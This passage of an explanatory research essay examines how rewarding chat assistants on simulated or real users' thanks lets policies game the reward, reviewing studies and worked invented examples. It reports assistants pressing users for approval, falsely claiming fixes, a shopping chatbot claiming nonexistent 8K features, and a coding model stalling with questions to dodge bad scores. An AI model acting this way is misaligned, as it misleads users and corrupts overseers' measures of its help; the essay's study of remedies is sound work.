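Simulated users also tend to stay too long. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested whether simulators ended conversations where real users had. They used an F1 score, which penalises both missed and premature endings and has a maximum of 100. GPT-4o scored 1.4 and GPT-4o-mini 15.3, while UserLM-8b, a smaller model trained on real users' messages, scored 63.5. Naous and colleagues point out that people typically leave without giving any feedback. A simulated user who stays will answer a check-in that a real user would never read, so training overstates how often check-ins get an answer.

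The same study tested how easily a simulated user abandons its original request. The user asked a question, such as who sang a certain song, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and suggested another topic. As the simulated user, GPT-4o stuck to its question 71% of the time and UserLM-8b 95% of the time. The booking assistant that learned to talk users out of travelling exploited a similar weakness. That tactic might have earned less reward if the users in its training had been as stubborn as real travellers.

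### Errors about unhappy customers

The value of thanks as evidence depends heavily on how people behave when the assistant hasn't helped them, and simulators may be least accurate about those people. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) took 374 real sales conversations and had a language model write the customer's next message at matching points. For customers who went on to buy, the simulated messages showed almost the same degree of interest as the real ones. For the 181 who didn't buy, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, and 21.9% of real messages weighed up the purchase, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones. The simulated customers kept discussing the product when real customers said they were busy or went quiet.

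*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in customer support rather than sales. When a delivery or service had failed, real customers were direct and often confrontational, while simulated ones stayed polite and controlled. If simulators generally soften the reactions of people who are badly served, it will be easier for a policy to leave simulated users content without helping them.

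A simulated user can be harder to win over through agreement than a real one. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its responses depended instead on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it disputed 21% of correct positions and 49% of incorrect ones, compared with 19% and 24% for people. A policy trained with that simulator would gain little from agreeing with the user and a good deal from being correct, which is arguably a better incentive than real users would provide. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude responded to agreement much as people did, so a developer would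 have to test the particular simulator it uses.

Training a model specifically to simulate users can narrow the gap between simulated and real users. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed people a real user's chat message beside a trained simulator's and asked which was real. The participants chose the simulator's message 57% of the time. That test covered single messages, and a simulator can sound human in each message while still being too patient over a whole conversation. Gul and colleagues tested whole conversations, and their trained simulator passed their naturalness test in 71.8% of them. It also avoids a fault of some earlier trained simulators, which could leave a conversation before explaining what they wanted.

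### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

Wang and colleagues at Tencent trained RLVER, a system for emotional support, using a simulated user's final emotion score as the reward. They call this reward verifiable because the simulator derives each change in its score through set reasoning steps, based on its persona, its goals and the conversation. These steps make the score more consistent and easier to inspect, but they don't check it against a real person's feelings. Wang and colleagues do cite earlier work in which the score correlated strongly with an established questionnaire about relationships.

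The best version raised a small model's average score from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100. The share of conversations that failed, scoring below 10, fell from 76% to 9%. But DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so the result mainly shows that the trained model became much better at comforting an unhappy person played by DeepSeek-V3. It could have learned general skills, habits that work on DeepSeek-V3 in particular, or both.

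The policy seems to have learned more than flattery. Praise and expressions of deep empathy both became more common during training, but they tended to lower the user's mood early on and raised it only later, which suggests that the policy learned when and how to use them. Wang and colleagues also checked that it wasn't simply writing longer replies. However, DeepSeek-V3 both supplied the reward and identified which strategies each reply used, so the evidence about strategies isn't independent of the reward.

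The best version wrote out its reasoning before each reply. Versions without that step tended to give safe, generic replies such as "I'm here for you", but still scored 61.7 and 68.3. Generic reassurance may therefore have produced much of the gain, although these versions also improved at offering practical suggestions, according to a language-model judge.

Making the simulated user harder to please did not help in Wang and colleagues' experiments. They built a more reserved user, which accepted 33.1% of the assistant's approaches, compared with 52.4% for the easier one. Policies trained with the reserved user did worse, even when they were tested on it. In that test, the version that reasoned first scored 44.7 when trained with the reserved user and 59.6 when trained with the easier one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a user who rarely responds well gives a weak policy too little to learn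 from.

Testing with a different simulator would expose tricks that work on only one model. Phan and colleagues tested their agents with nine simulated users not used in training. Agents trained with their purpose-built simulator, MIMESIS, beat agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user with all nine. But if all language models share a weakness, such as staying polite to an agent that has failed them, only testing with real people would reveal it.

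### Asking the simulated user in private

Simulated users, like real ones, can leave their opinion of a reply unstated. In Naous and colleagues' 2026 work on latent feedback, the simulator writes a hidden assessment of the assistant's reply before it writes the user's next message. The assessment contains a thought, a rating from 1 to 5, a note on whether the assistant followed instructions, a label for the user's reaction and, where there is praise or criticism, a few words of feedback. In one example, the simulated user sends only the text of an error message, but the hidden rating is 1. The average rating over the conversation can then serve as the reward.

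This weakens steering that relies on users being polite. If a simulator of this kind played the woman in the taxi queue, it could type "Yes, thanks" and privately rate the help 2. Asking "All sorted now?" would still produce a polite yes, but the yes wouldn't raise the rating, and the question might even lower it if it annoyed the user.

The rating still depends on the conversation, though, and the policy writes half of that. Naous and colleagues' simulator works in this order:

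P(assessment, message | history) = P(assessment | history) × P(message | assessment, history)

The history includes everything the policy has claimed. Suppose the line reset fails and the assistant writes that it worked. The simulated user has no access to the reset tool, so its private rating will probably be honest but high. Naous and colleagues made this more likely by restricting the private thoughts to things a user could notice. That restriction is realistic, but it gives the simulator the same partial view that Lang and colleagues blame for deceptive inflation. The history also includes the simulated user's earlier messages. If the policy has already prompted a "thank you so much", a model continuing that conversation might give a rating to match.

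The ratings are also a problem because the real users in the training data never gave any. Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred what they thought from their conversations, following instructions that defined praise as expressions of gratitude or satisfaction. Unprompted thanks are a reasonable sign of satisfaction. But nobody asked these users what they privately thought, so a simulator trained on such labels can learn to connect gratitude with satisfaction even where a real user was only being polite.

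Naous and colleagues checked their simulators against 909 conversations that people had rated. The trained simulators' private ratings had correlations of 0.38 to 0.40 with the people's ratings, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for ordinary models of the same sizes prompted to act as users. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings ranked the conversations identically, so the trained simulators are an improvement but still far from a substitute for asking people.

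They then used the ratings to train a small assistant and tested it on separate tasks, each with a checklist of requirements. The share of requirements it met rose from 28.8% to 41.4%. Training with the same simulated user but with rewards from an outside judge took more than twice as much computing and reached 41.1%, a difference well within the noise. The assistant became better at doing what people ask, but the test can't show whether it also learned to steer them, because it graded single replies to fixed prompts, with no user to influence.

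MIMESIS has better-grounded private thoughts because Phan and colleagues trained it partly on conversations whose participants had reported why they sent each message and how they reacted to the replies. A separate "coach" model turns the simulator's private thought and next message into notes on how the agent could have served the user better. Training then moves the agent towards the replies it would favour if it could read those notes. The agent gets a separate reward for completing the task, but no satisfaction score that it could learn to raise. The notes could still mislead it. For example, if the simulated user dislikes hearing about errors, the coach may advise the agent to sound more confident.

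### What judges and reward models make of thanks

A language-model judge takes no part in the conversation, but it may also give generous ratings, as simulated users do. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the survey that their human customers had completed, on scales with three to five options. It rated the agent 1.11 points higher than the customers did for human-likeness and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use it again, but 0.15 points lower for completing the task.

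A lenient judge does little harm in training if it is equally lenient toward every conversation. Advantages are calculated relative to the group, so adding a point to every score doesn't change them. Leniency becomes a problem when the judge raises the scores of only some conversations, such as those in which the user says thank you. Zhou and colleagues' averages can't show whether this happens.

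Their human customers' ratings are also an imperfect standard for evaluating judges. The customers rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check as successes. Zhou and colleagues explain that the check accepts only one final state, so it can fail a conversation in which the agent correctly refused a request or found another valid solution. Some customers may also have believed an agent that wrongly said it had finished, as in the false successes that Advani counted. The survey doesn't distinguish these cases.

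Reward models fitted to preferences have a different gap. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, give the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B after the same conversation x:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A | x) − r(B | x) )

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function. Suppose two replies score 1.0 and 0.4 when the user has just complained, and 3.0 and 2.4 when the user has just said thank you. The difference is 0.6 in both cases, so the model predicts the same 65% preference for the first reply. The two extra points for thanks cancel out, so comparing replies to the same message can never show that those points are wrong.

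In single-reply training, the two extra points cancel again because all the candidates answer the same message. In whole-conversation training, the users in different rollouts have said different things by the fourth turn, so a policy that drew thanks in the third turn would get the extra points on its next reply. Verhoeven and colleagues added a training term that keeps scores centred, which should limit this drift, but the drift still has to be measured for each reward model.

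In their own measurements, they described each of the assistant's replies with 84 features, including 28 for emotion and four for politeness, and examined which ones predicted how well reward models ranked pairs of replies. The models relied too heavily on simple cues, such as length and compliance with the request, when they scored pairs they hadn't seen before. Features for sycophancy, meaning undue support for the user's view, mattered little overall. None of the 84 features records whether the user said thank you, so the results would not show whether the models favor conversations with grateful users.

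A policy can quickly learn to exploit a fixed grader. When Gul and colleagues trained their simulator against an unchanging detector of human-like text, it reached the top score within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. To counter this, they retrained the detector every 25 steps on fresh examples. Someone training a support assistant could retrain a judge the same way, but would need fresh conversations with known outcomes. Gul and colleagues always knew which messages were human, whereas a transcript that ends in thanks doesn't show whether the user's phone works.

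### Editing the thanks out

Researchers could measure how much a user's thanks affect a judge's scores by changing only the thanks. They would start with successful and unsuccessful support transcripts whose outcomes the company's records confirm. From each transcript that ends in thanks, they would make one copy without the thanks and another with a neutral message of similar length in their place, such as "OK, I'm heading off now." They would also remove any "You're welcome!" from the assistant, since it would reveal that the user had said thanks. They would add thanks to transcripts that end in silence. The judge's sensitivity to thanks is the average difference in score between versions of the same transcript with and without them.

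A user's unprompted thanks are useful evidence when the judge can't tell whether the reset worked. In the earlier invented example, they justified raising the probability of help from 0.60 to 0.90. If the transcript includes the tool's report that the reset failed, thanks should change the score very little, since a large increase would reward the user's politeness or mistaken belief that the reset worked.

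A second edit would test whether the judge gives less credit to thanks that the assistant pressed for. The researchers would insert "Are you happy with my help?" before the same thanks and score the transcript again. In the invented example, thanks given under pressure justified a value of only 0.69. A judge that gives both kinds of thanks the same credit will reward a policy for asking.

If the differences between copies had a standard deviation of one point on a ten-point scale, 400 transcripts would be enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.1 points. This precision is useful because even a tiny bonus can matter when rollouts are otherwise equal.

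Researchers could use the same edits to test a simulator that rates in private. They could insert a "thank you so much" into the simulated user's earlier messages, leave the assistant's replies unchanged, and see whether the next private rating goes up.

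## Telling a genuine check-in from a request for approval

Suppose, as an invented example, that a support assistant fixes the phone connection for 60% of its users and ends each chat with a neutral question, such as "Does a web page open now, or do you still get an error?" Everyone answers. Of the users it helped, 80% say the page opens, and the rest report an error because they checked before the phone had reconnected. Of the users it didn't help, 10% mistakenly say the page opens. That answer is eight times as likely from a user the assistant helped as from one it didn't, so it raises the probability that the assistant helped from 60% to 92%. A reported error lowers the probability to 25%.

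Suppose the assistant asks, "I hope I've been able to help today?" and almost everyone says yes, including 94% of the people whose phones still don't work.

| | Neutral question | Request for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Yes from users it helped | 80% | 98% |
| Yes from the others | 10% | 94% |
| Probability of help after a yes | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Probability of help after a no | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Unhelped users who say no, out of 40 | 36 | 2 |

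A no to the request for approval is still informative, but fewer than four users in a hundred give one. The difference matters most if the assistant tries again after each no. If the second attempt works for half the people who still need it, the neutral question leads to 18 more working phones per 100 users, and the request for approval leads to about one. The neutral question also puts 12 people whose phones were fine through a needless extra round. Yet a grader that awards 1 for a yes would give the neutral question an average of 0.52 and the request for approval 0.96.

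A check-in is genuine if the user could answer no, and if the answer is informative about the outcome and changes what the assistant does next. Whether a question meets this standard can depend on when the assistant asks it. "Did that work?" is a good question when a user has just restarted her phone, but nearly worthless when she is still reading the instructions.

### Five criteria, and where each misleads

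Someone reading a transcript can put five questions to a check-in:

1. Is it easy for the user to say no?
2. Does it name something the user can check?
3. Does it come after the user could have tried the advice?
4. Does the assistant act on a no?
5. Would the assistant ask it if no grader saw the answer?

The message "All sorted now?" fails at least the first three tests if it is sent to a woman in a taxi queue who hasn't restarted her phone. Asking her whether a web page opens, once she has had time to restart, passes them. However, none of the five tests works as a strict rule.

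The answer that makes the assistant look bad should be easy to give, because a check-in can reveal a problem only if users are willing to report it. A no to "Anything else?" is very easy to give, but it makes the assistant look good. Some questions are still necessary even though they are hard to answer honestly. If a user's messages hint at suicide, an assistant should ask whether she is safe tonight, however painful it is to say no.

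A question about something visible makes the user look before answering, but an AI could choose something that is nearly always true. For example, a woman whose phone still has no data will honestly answer yes to "Is the roaming switch green now?" What she checks has to bear on her original request. Some help, such as an explanation, has no visible result, and only the user can report whether it now makes sense to her.

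Timing is also an imperfect guide. Waiting usually helps, because a question sent with the restart advice can't establish whether the restart worked. But if the assistant waits until the next day, the woman may say yes because a shop has fixed her phone, and the assistant would get credit for the shop's work. Other good questions have to come early, such as "Can you get to the settings menu from there?", which saves her from instructions she can't follow.

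The best sign in a transcript that the answer mattered is that the assistant acts on a no. But an assistant can also respond by pressing the user to change her answer instead of fixing her phone. When she writes "No, still nothing", it replies that the connection can take a while to show and that she should be online by now, then asks whether she can see it yet. By the third round, she may say yes just to end the conversation. A no can also matter when the assistant can't act on it. During a network outage, the assistant has nothing left to offer, but the company's engineers still learn from users' answers which areas are down.

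The test that comes closest to separating a check-in from steering is whether the assistant would still ask if nobody were scoring the chat. It is also the hardest to apply, because a transcript shows only what the model did. Telling a model that nobody will score the chat tests how it reacts to being told so. It would be better to train two copies, one with a grader that sees users' answers and one with a grader that doesn't, and compare how often they ask. Even then, both copies may already say "All sorted?" before this training starts, so an empty question would pass. A model may also ask good clarifying questions only because training rewarded the conversations that contained them, as happened with Wu and colleagues' writing assistant, so useful questions could fail.

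### Why one transcript rarely settles it

A few transcripts are enough on their own to show that a check-in wasn't genuine. In one such case, the assistant asks whether its fix worked, the user writes "still nothing", and the assistant answers that it is glad to have fixed the problem. Most transcripts end with a question, a yes and a goodbye, so telling a genuine check-in from a request for approval takes further evidence.

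Suppose a check-in's wording looks harmless and any pressure comes from a tone built up over many turns. Under the figures above, a yes is 1.9 times as likely from a policy that presses (96%) as from one that asks neutrally (52%). A yes in one chat is therefore weak evidence of pressure, but ten yeses in ten chats would be about 480 times as likely from the policy that presses.

However, this calculation assumes that both assistants fix 60% of phones. If both fixed every phone, the neutral question would get a yes 80% of the time and the pressing one 98%, so pressing would make ten yeses in a row only about eight times as likely. Reading more transcripts doesn't show whether a long run of yeses came from pressing or from excellent help, so a company needs something to compare the answers with.

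### Four measurements

The most direct check is to compare users' answers with an independent outcome, a measure of help that the policy's wording cannot directly change. For the phone company, this could be a log of whether the line carried any data in the hour after the chat, though the log has its own errors, since a phone in flight mode uses no data either. The company should calculate how often people say yes when the line recovered and how often they say yes when it didn't. With 400 logged chats, about 160 would be failures, enough to estimate a 10% rate of false yeses to within about five percentage points.

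A single figure for how often answers match the log would be misleading. If an assistant fixes 95% of phones and every user says yes, the answers match the log 95% of the time and contain no information at all. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

κ is 0 when the answers match the logged outcomes no better than chance and 1 when they match perfectly. In the invented example, answers to the neutral question match 84% of the time, against 50% expected by chance, so κ is 0.68. The request for approval has a κ of only 0.05, because its answers match 61% of the time when chance alone would give 59%.

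A company without good logs can still test the wording by randomly giving half its users the policy's own closing question and the other half a fixed neutral one. Random assignment should give the two groups about the same share of working phones, so a large gap in yeses must come mostly from the wording. Here the gap would be 44 points, about three quarters of it from people whose phones don't work and the rest from people with working phones who would otherwise have said no by mistake. The company can't separate these two sources without checking whether the phones work for at least some users.

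The company can test whether a question helps by deleting it from a random half of the chats and comparing the repairs and the grader's scores. If the neutral question leads to 18 more repairs per 100 users, about 100 chats in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The request for approval leads to only one more repair per 100 users, so the same chance of detection would require about 26,000 chats in each group. A small trial that finds no benefit therefore doesn't prove that a question is useless. But if deleting a question clearly lowers the score and barely changes the number of repairs, the policy was probably asking it to raise the score.

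The last measurement is how the policy responds after the user says no. Researchers can take simulated conversations in which the user said yes, change the answer to no, and run the policy from that point several times. They then count how often it tries a new step, passes the user to a person, or repeats the question. They also have to check whether the phone ends up working, because an assistant that wears users down will look attentive if researchers count only its replies.

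These tests work best together, because a policy may ask an accurate question and ignore the answer. κ would then be high, but deleting the question would not affect repairs.

### How hospitals keep check-ins apart from survey scores

American hospitals have a comparable incentive. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, oversees HCAHPS, a 32-question survey of recent hospital patients, and publishes each hospital's results. The scores began to count in October 2012 in the Value-Based Purchasing program, which adjusts what hospitals are paid, according to a timeline in CMS's *HCAHPS DRAFT Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2024). The program uses "top-box" scores, the share of patients who choose the most favourable answers.

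Nurses have to ask patients how they are, and the patient survey rules restrict something narrower. Training slides from HCAHPS (2026) tell hospitals, "Do not influence patients about HCAHPS Survey". *Roles and Responsibilities*, from the survey company Fields Research, is more specific and says hospitals must not use the survey's wording or response categories when they communicate with patients. A nurse who asks "Has the pain eased since the tablet?" needs the answer to decide what to do. Many of the survey's questions, however, offer answers from "never" to "always", so a nurse who tells a departing patient that the ward hopes it always explained things clearly is coaching him to give the top answer.

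The wording rule suggests a simple check on a chat assistant. Developers could track how closely the assistant's questions resemble the criteria of the language-model judge over the course of training. For example, if the judge's instructions include "Did the user confirm that the problem was resolved?", the assistant's closing line might drift towards "Can you confirm that your problem is resolved?" This can happen even if the assistant never sees the instructions, because lines that get users to confirm score higher. Some resemblance is innocent, since a good technician would also ask "Is it working?"

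Hospitals also aren't allowed to choose which patients are surveyed. Under an HCAHPS bulletin (2009), contact between hospital and patient before, during or after the stay must not influence the patient's chance of receiving the survey. Without that rule, a hospital could steer the survey towards its most grateful patients. A chat assistant would do much the same if it asked for confirmation only when the user already sounded pleased. A company could check for this by comparing the repair rate among users who were asked with the rate among users who weren't.

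According to HCAHPS, approved outside companies handle 99.98% of the surveys, patients are picked at random, and the staff who cared for them should not be able to identify who replied. A chat assistant, by contrast, writes its own question, chooses when to ask it and reads the answer. CMS also requires hospitals to aim for at least 300 completed surveys over four quarters, and it does not endorse using the scores to compare individual staff members, because such comparisons are unreliable without large samples.

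These rules show where regulators expected trouble, but they are not evidence of how far coaching raises scores. One experiment found no inflation where it might have been expected. *The influence of demand characteristics and social desirability on clients' ratings* (2013) describes a trial in which 102 psychotherapy clients rated their working relationship with their therapist after each of their first three sessions. The researchers randomly assigned each client to one of three conditions: filling in the form in front of the therapist and discussing it straight away, filling it in alone and discussing it at the next session, or filling it in alone knowing that the therapist would not see it.

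The ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. They also did not correlate with a measure of how much clients wanted to look good, though they did correlate with an established measure of the same relationship. With about 34 clients per group, the trial could have missed a moderate effect, because the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be nearly half a standard deviation in any one session. Still, the result fits the British trial in which patients were equally satisfied whether their questionnaires went to their own practice or to a researcher. The presence of an interested party doesn't necessarily bias an answer. The therapists also gave clients a reason to be frank, because a low rating led to a conversation about what to change. The trial didn't test whether this explains the result, but the same explanation could apply to a support assistant that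 makes clear it has something else to try.

Some clinicians check understanding by asking questions that patients can't answer with a polite yes. In teach-back, a nurse who has explained a new medicine asks the patient to describe how he will take it, then explains again if he gets it wrong. If asked "Do you understand?", he would probably say yes whether or not he did. A support assistant could similarly ask "Which menu will you open first?" instead of "Is that clear?"

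Teach-back tests whether a user understood the explanation, but a user can accurately repeat bad advice. If a grader rewarded correct repetition, a policy could raise its score by giving instructions that are short and easy to recite, whether or not they fix the phone. A woman in a taxi queue may also resent being asked to repeat the instructions. Teach-back makes most sense when a misunderstanding would have serious consequences and the outcome won't be known for days.

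### How often models check understanding

Any penalty on requests for approval would apply to models that have asked too few questions in the studies so far. For *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English teaching and charity fundraising. They gave GPT-3.5 each conversation up to a message by the supporter, teacher or fundraiser and had it write that message instead. A second model labelled clarifying questions, follow-up questions and plain acknowledgements such as "I see".

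GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain any of these. Follow-up questions appeared in 28% of human supporters' messages and 11% of GPT-3.5's. Clarifying questions appeared in 3% of human supporters' messages and none of GPT-3.5's.

Preference training seems to be part of the reason. Shaikh and colleagues trained a small open model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. The longer they trained it, the less its choices about when to ask questions matched people's. Questions were less common in the preferred replies (13.8%) than in the rejected ones (18.4%). Those preferences were synthetic, so they don't show that people dislike being asked. But models trained on human feedback also used these kinds of message less often after training, by 7% with one method and 12% with another. People comparing two replies may well favour the one that does the task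 without asking first.

Real chat logs show a similar shortage. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found that AI assistants asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, while users did so in 6% of theirs. When people played both parts, the rates were 2% for the assistant and 3% for the user. The AI assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns.

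Misunderstandings also tended to persist. In one set of logs, 12% of users' first turns were attempts to correct or rephrase something, and after such a turn, the chance of another on the next turn rose to 30%. In Bing Chat logs, that chance rose from 8% to 32%. Some requests are harder than others, which would produce part of this pattern even if early mistakes had no lasting effect.

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues used one of these collections to build a test of 1,740 opening requests, only some of which needed a question in reply. Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 23% on average, below the 33% expected from guessing. They almost always answered directly, so they correctly handled 96% of the requests that needed no question but asked the appropriate kind of question for only 2% of the rest.

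The test's standard for when a clarifying question is needed is debatable. A separate model, trained to forecast how users would react, selected the requests, and its forecasts were only moderately better than chance. "What causes tailbone pain?" counts as needing clarification, though many people would prefer a list of causes. Using a similar forecaster to determine when a small Llama model should ask raised the Llama model's score to 54%, but some of that gain may reflect agreement between two forecasters built the same way. None of the seven models is recent, and later ones may ask more questions.

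These studies mostly count questions asked before the help, about what the user wants or means, rather than questions asked afterwards, such as "Did that work?" Training could reduce one kind and increase the other. Han and colleagues' reward for hearts halved the follow-up questions at the end of replies, while a reward for users' confirmations would tend to increase them. A policy could end up asking too few questions at the start of a chat and too many at the end.

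### Would a penalty remove useful questions too?

A flat penalty on questions could do that, depending on what else the policy is rewarded for. The table continues the invented example in which the assistant tries again after a user answers no. The penalty is 0.05 for each closing question, and an assumed 20% of users offer thanks without being asked.

| Average reward | No question | Neutral question | Request for approval |
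|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a working phone | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| The same, with the penalty | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 1 for a yes or thanks | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| The same, with the penalty | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

When the reward depends on the phone's condition, a small penalty removes the request for approval but keeps the neutral question, which leads to enough extra repairs to be worth the penalty. When the reward depends on the user's words, the worry is justified, because the same penalty changes nothing and raising it makes matters worse. The neutral question stops being worthwhile at a penalty of 0.32, while the request for approval remains worthwhile until 0.76.

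A penalty aimed at leading wording does better. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of requests for approval and wrongly flags 10% of neutral questions, and each flag subtracts 0.6 from the reward. Even if the user's words are still rewarded, the average reward is 0.46 for the neutral question, 0.42 for the request for approval and 0.20 for silence. But the neutral question leads by only 0.04, and that lead disappears if the policy learns a way of asking for approval that the classifier misses often enough.

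Setting a target for the number of questions would be no better. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying questions when necessary and to use follow-up questions to keep the conversation going. Its follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42% of messages, far above the 28% for human supporters. Its agreement with people about where to ask them improved from a κ of 0.12 to 0.26, still below the 0.36 between two people. Clarifying questions remained rare, at about 1%, and agreement about where to ask them was slightly worse than chance.

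Some errors are unavoidable where nobody can check the outcome. A counselling assistant that asks "Have I understood you correctly?" has no record, such as a phone log, to show that the question was needed, and a classifier may mislabel it as a request for reassurance. Developers could exempt certain questions from the penalty, starting with those about a user's safety, and accept that a policy may learn to disguise a few requests for approval as exempt questions. They would also have to watch for steering that doesn't use questions. If "All sorted now?" is penalized, the policy can write "That should be you all sorted!" instead, and many users will still say thanks.

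## Rewards that are harder to raise by steering the user

Penalizing requests for approval does little good if the model still gets more reward whenever the user sounds satisfied. Developers can instead score something other than the user's closing words, ask the user later, or withhold credit for changing the user's mind, but all of these leave some steering possible.

| Remedy | Steering it blocks | Steering it may leave open |
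|---|---|---|
| Reward only completed tasks | Drawing out thanks, claiming false success | Talking users into whatever counts as a completed task |
| Rate the help after its consequences | Raising false hopes | Talking users out of their goal |
| Have someone else ask later | Leading questions, well-timed goodbyes | Influencing who answers |
| Hide the user's last words | Closing lines that draw thanks | Advice that only sounds right |
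| Give no credit for changing the user's mind | Pressure and false assurances | Habits the model already has |
| Penalise known habits | Wording that a judge can recognise | Failures that the judge can't see |

### Rewarding only completed tasks

The simplest way to keep a user's thanks from affecting the reward is to ignore what the user says and check what happened. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained customer-service agents on 165 retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o playing the customer. An agent received a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Thanks from the customer didn't change the reward, and an agent couldn't raise it by falsely saying "You're booked", because the database would contain no booking.

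The agents became more capable. On a revised version of the benchmark, the largest agent's success rate rose from 58.2% to 67.3% on retail tasks and from 31.1% to 45.4% on airline tasks. On telecom tasks, which the training didn't include, it rose from 19.3% to 28.3%. The model had scored 24.8% on telecom tasks before an earlier round of fine-tuning lowered its score, so most of that gain was a recovery. These scores don't show whether the agents also steered customers less.

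The reward also ignores what the agent tells the customer. The original benchmark required agents to pass on certain facts, such as how many items were in stock, but Zhao, Wang and colleagues dropped that requirement because it interfered with learning to use the tools. An agent that fails therefore gets 0 whether it admits the failure or hides it. This removes the incentive to claim false success but doesn't reward honesty, which matters because Advani found that agents often claim success when they have failed.

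Bookings suit this kind of reward because each training task includes the customer's goal in writing, and the database shows at once whether the agent has met it. In a live service, nobody writes the goal down first, so a travel company's assistant that was rewarded for every completed booking could increase its reward by talking hesitant customers into trips.

Advice is harder to score, because its results may take years to appear and depend partly on luck and on whether the person follows it. The only evidence of comfort is how the person feels. Researchers can measure feelings, but it takes a lot of work. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a trial that compared students using an AI well-being tool with a control group over time, on a scale covering feelings such as calm, anxiety and anger. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes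 an experiment on giving up AI assistants, in which participants completed surveys before and after, eleven daily surveys, and a follow-up two weeks later. Trials like these can show whether one version of an assistant leaves people better off on average than another, but they can't provide the score for every conversation that training needs.

Some companies record what users do after the assistant replies. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on its users' responses. According to daily.dev's summary, the model's edits persisted 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the model also learned to avoid bad scores by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, and Cursor had to change the reward.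 A support assistant scored only on the repairs it attempts could stall in the same way. Awarding 0 for every unfinished task, as in *MUA-RL*, would prevent that.

### Rating advice after its consequences

When the grader can't check the outcome in a database, it can wait until the user finds out how things went. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *RLHS* that a rating at the end of a chat depends on what the user expects to happen next, and the assistant can raise those expectations. If the user gives the rating later, it can reflect what actually happened.

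Suppose that resetting a phone line restores mobile data half the time, and that a user rates the chat from 0 to 10 by how likely she thinks it is that her data will return. An assistant that says resets work about half the time gets a 5, while one that promises data within minutes gets a 9. If she instead rates the chat after trying her phone, she gives it a 10 when the data is back and a 0 when it isn't, so both assistants average 5.

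Waiting for real consequences is slow and could let people come to harm. Liang and colleagues therefore have a language model simulate the user's decision and its result, and show the result to whoever rates the conversation. The simulation doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive to oversell. If it wrongly makes 70% of resets succeed, both assistants average 7, and the confident one still gains nothing. But this works only if the simulating model doesn't rely on the assistant's claims. If it read "I've reset your line", it would probably simulate a working phone.

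One test of the method used a shopping chatbot. A simulated customer needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see which products had it. The customer could buy one of three products or none. When training used ratings from the end of the chat, satisfaction rose while the benefit to customers fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. After training with simulated consequences, it said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

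Two hundred people then shopped with one of the two chatbots. They rated it, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again.

| Result | Trained on end-of-chat ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who chose to return the product | 64% | 23% |

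The first ratings barely differed, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

This case was easy to simulate because a television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't. The purchases weren't real, and the chatbot's answers came from a prepared set. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

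Hindsight may also miss some steering. People who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating, so if a chatbot had talked them out of a product they needed, they would have had no more reason to complain the second time than the first. To catch that, the simulation would have to show what would have happened if they had bought the product.

### Having someone else ask later

A phone company could text its customers the next day to ask whether their data is working. Because the assistant would no longer choose the wording or the timing, a leading question or a friendly goodbye would have less influence on the answer. The company would also catch many false claims of a fix, since the woman in the taxi queue would probably have tried her phone by then and noticed that her data had never come back.

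Many people won't reply, though. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that 439 of 1,182 users (37.1%) of Character.AI, a companion-chatbot service, completed a second survey about a year after the first, and the analysis had to correct for dropouts. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers kept people involved with frequent reminders, weekly surveys, interviews and a follow-up four weeks after the last interview. Replying to one text message takes far less effort, but a phone company's customers haven't volunteered for research.

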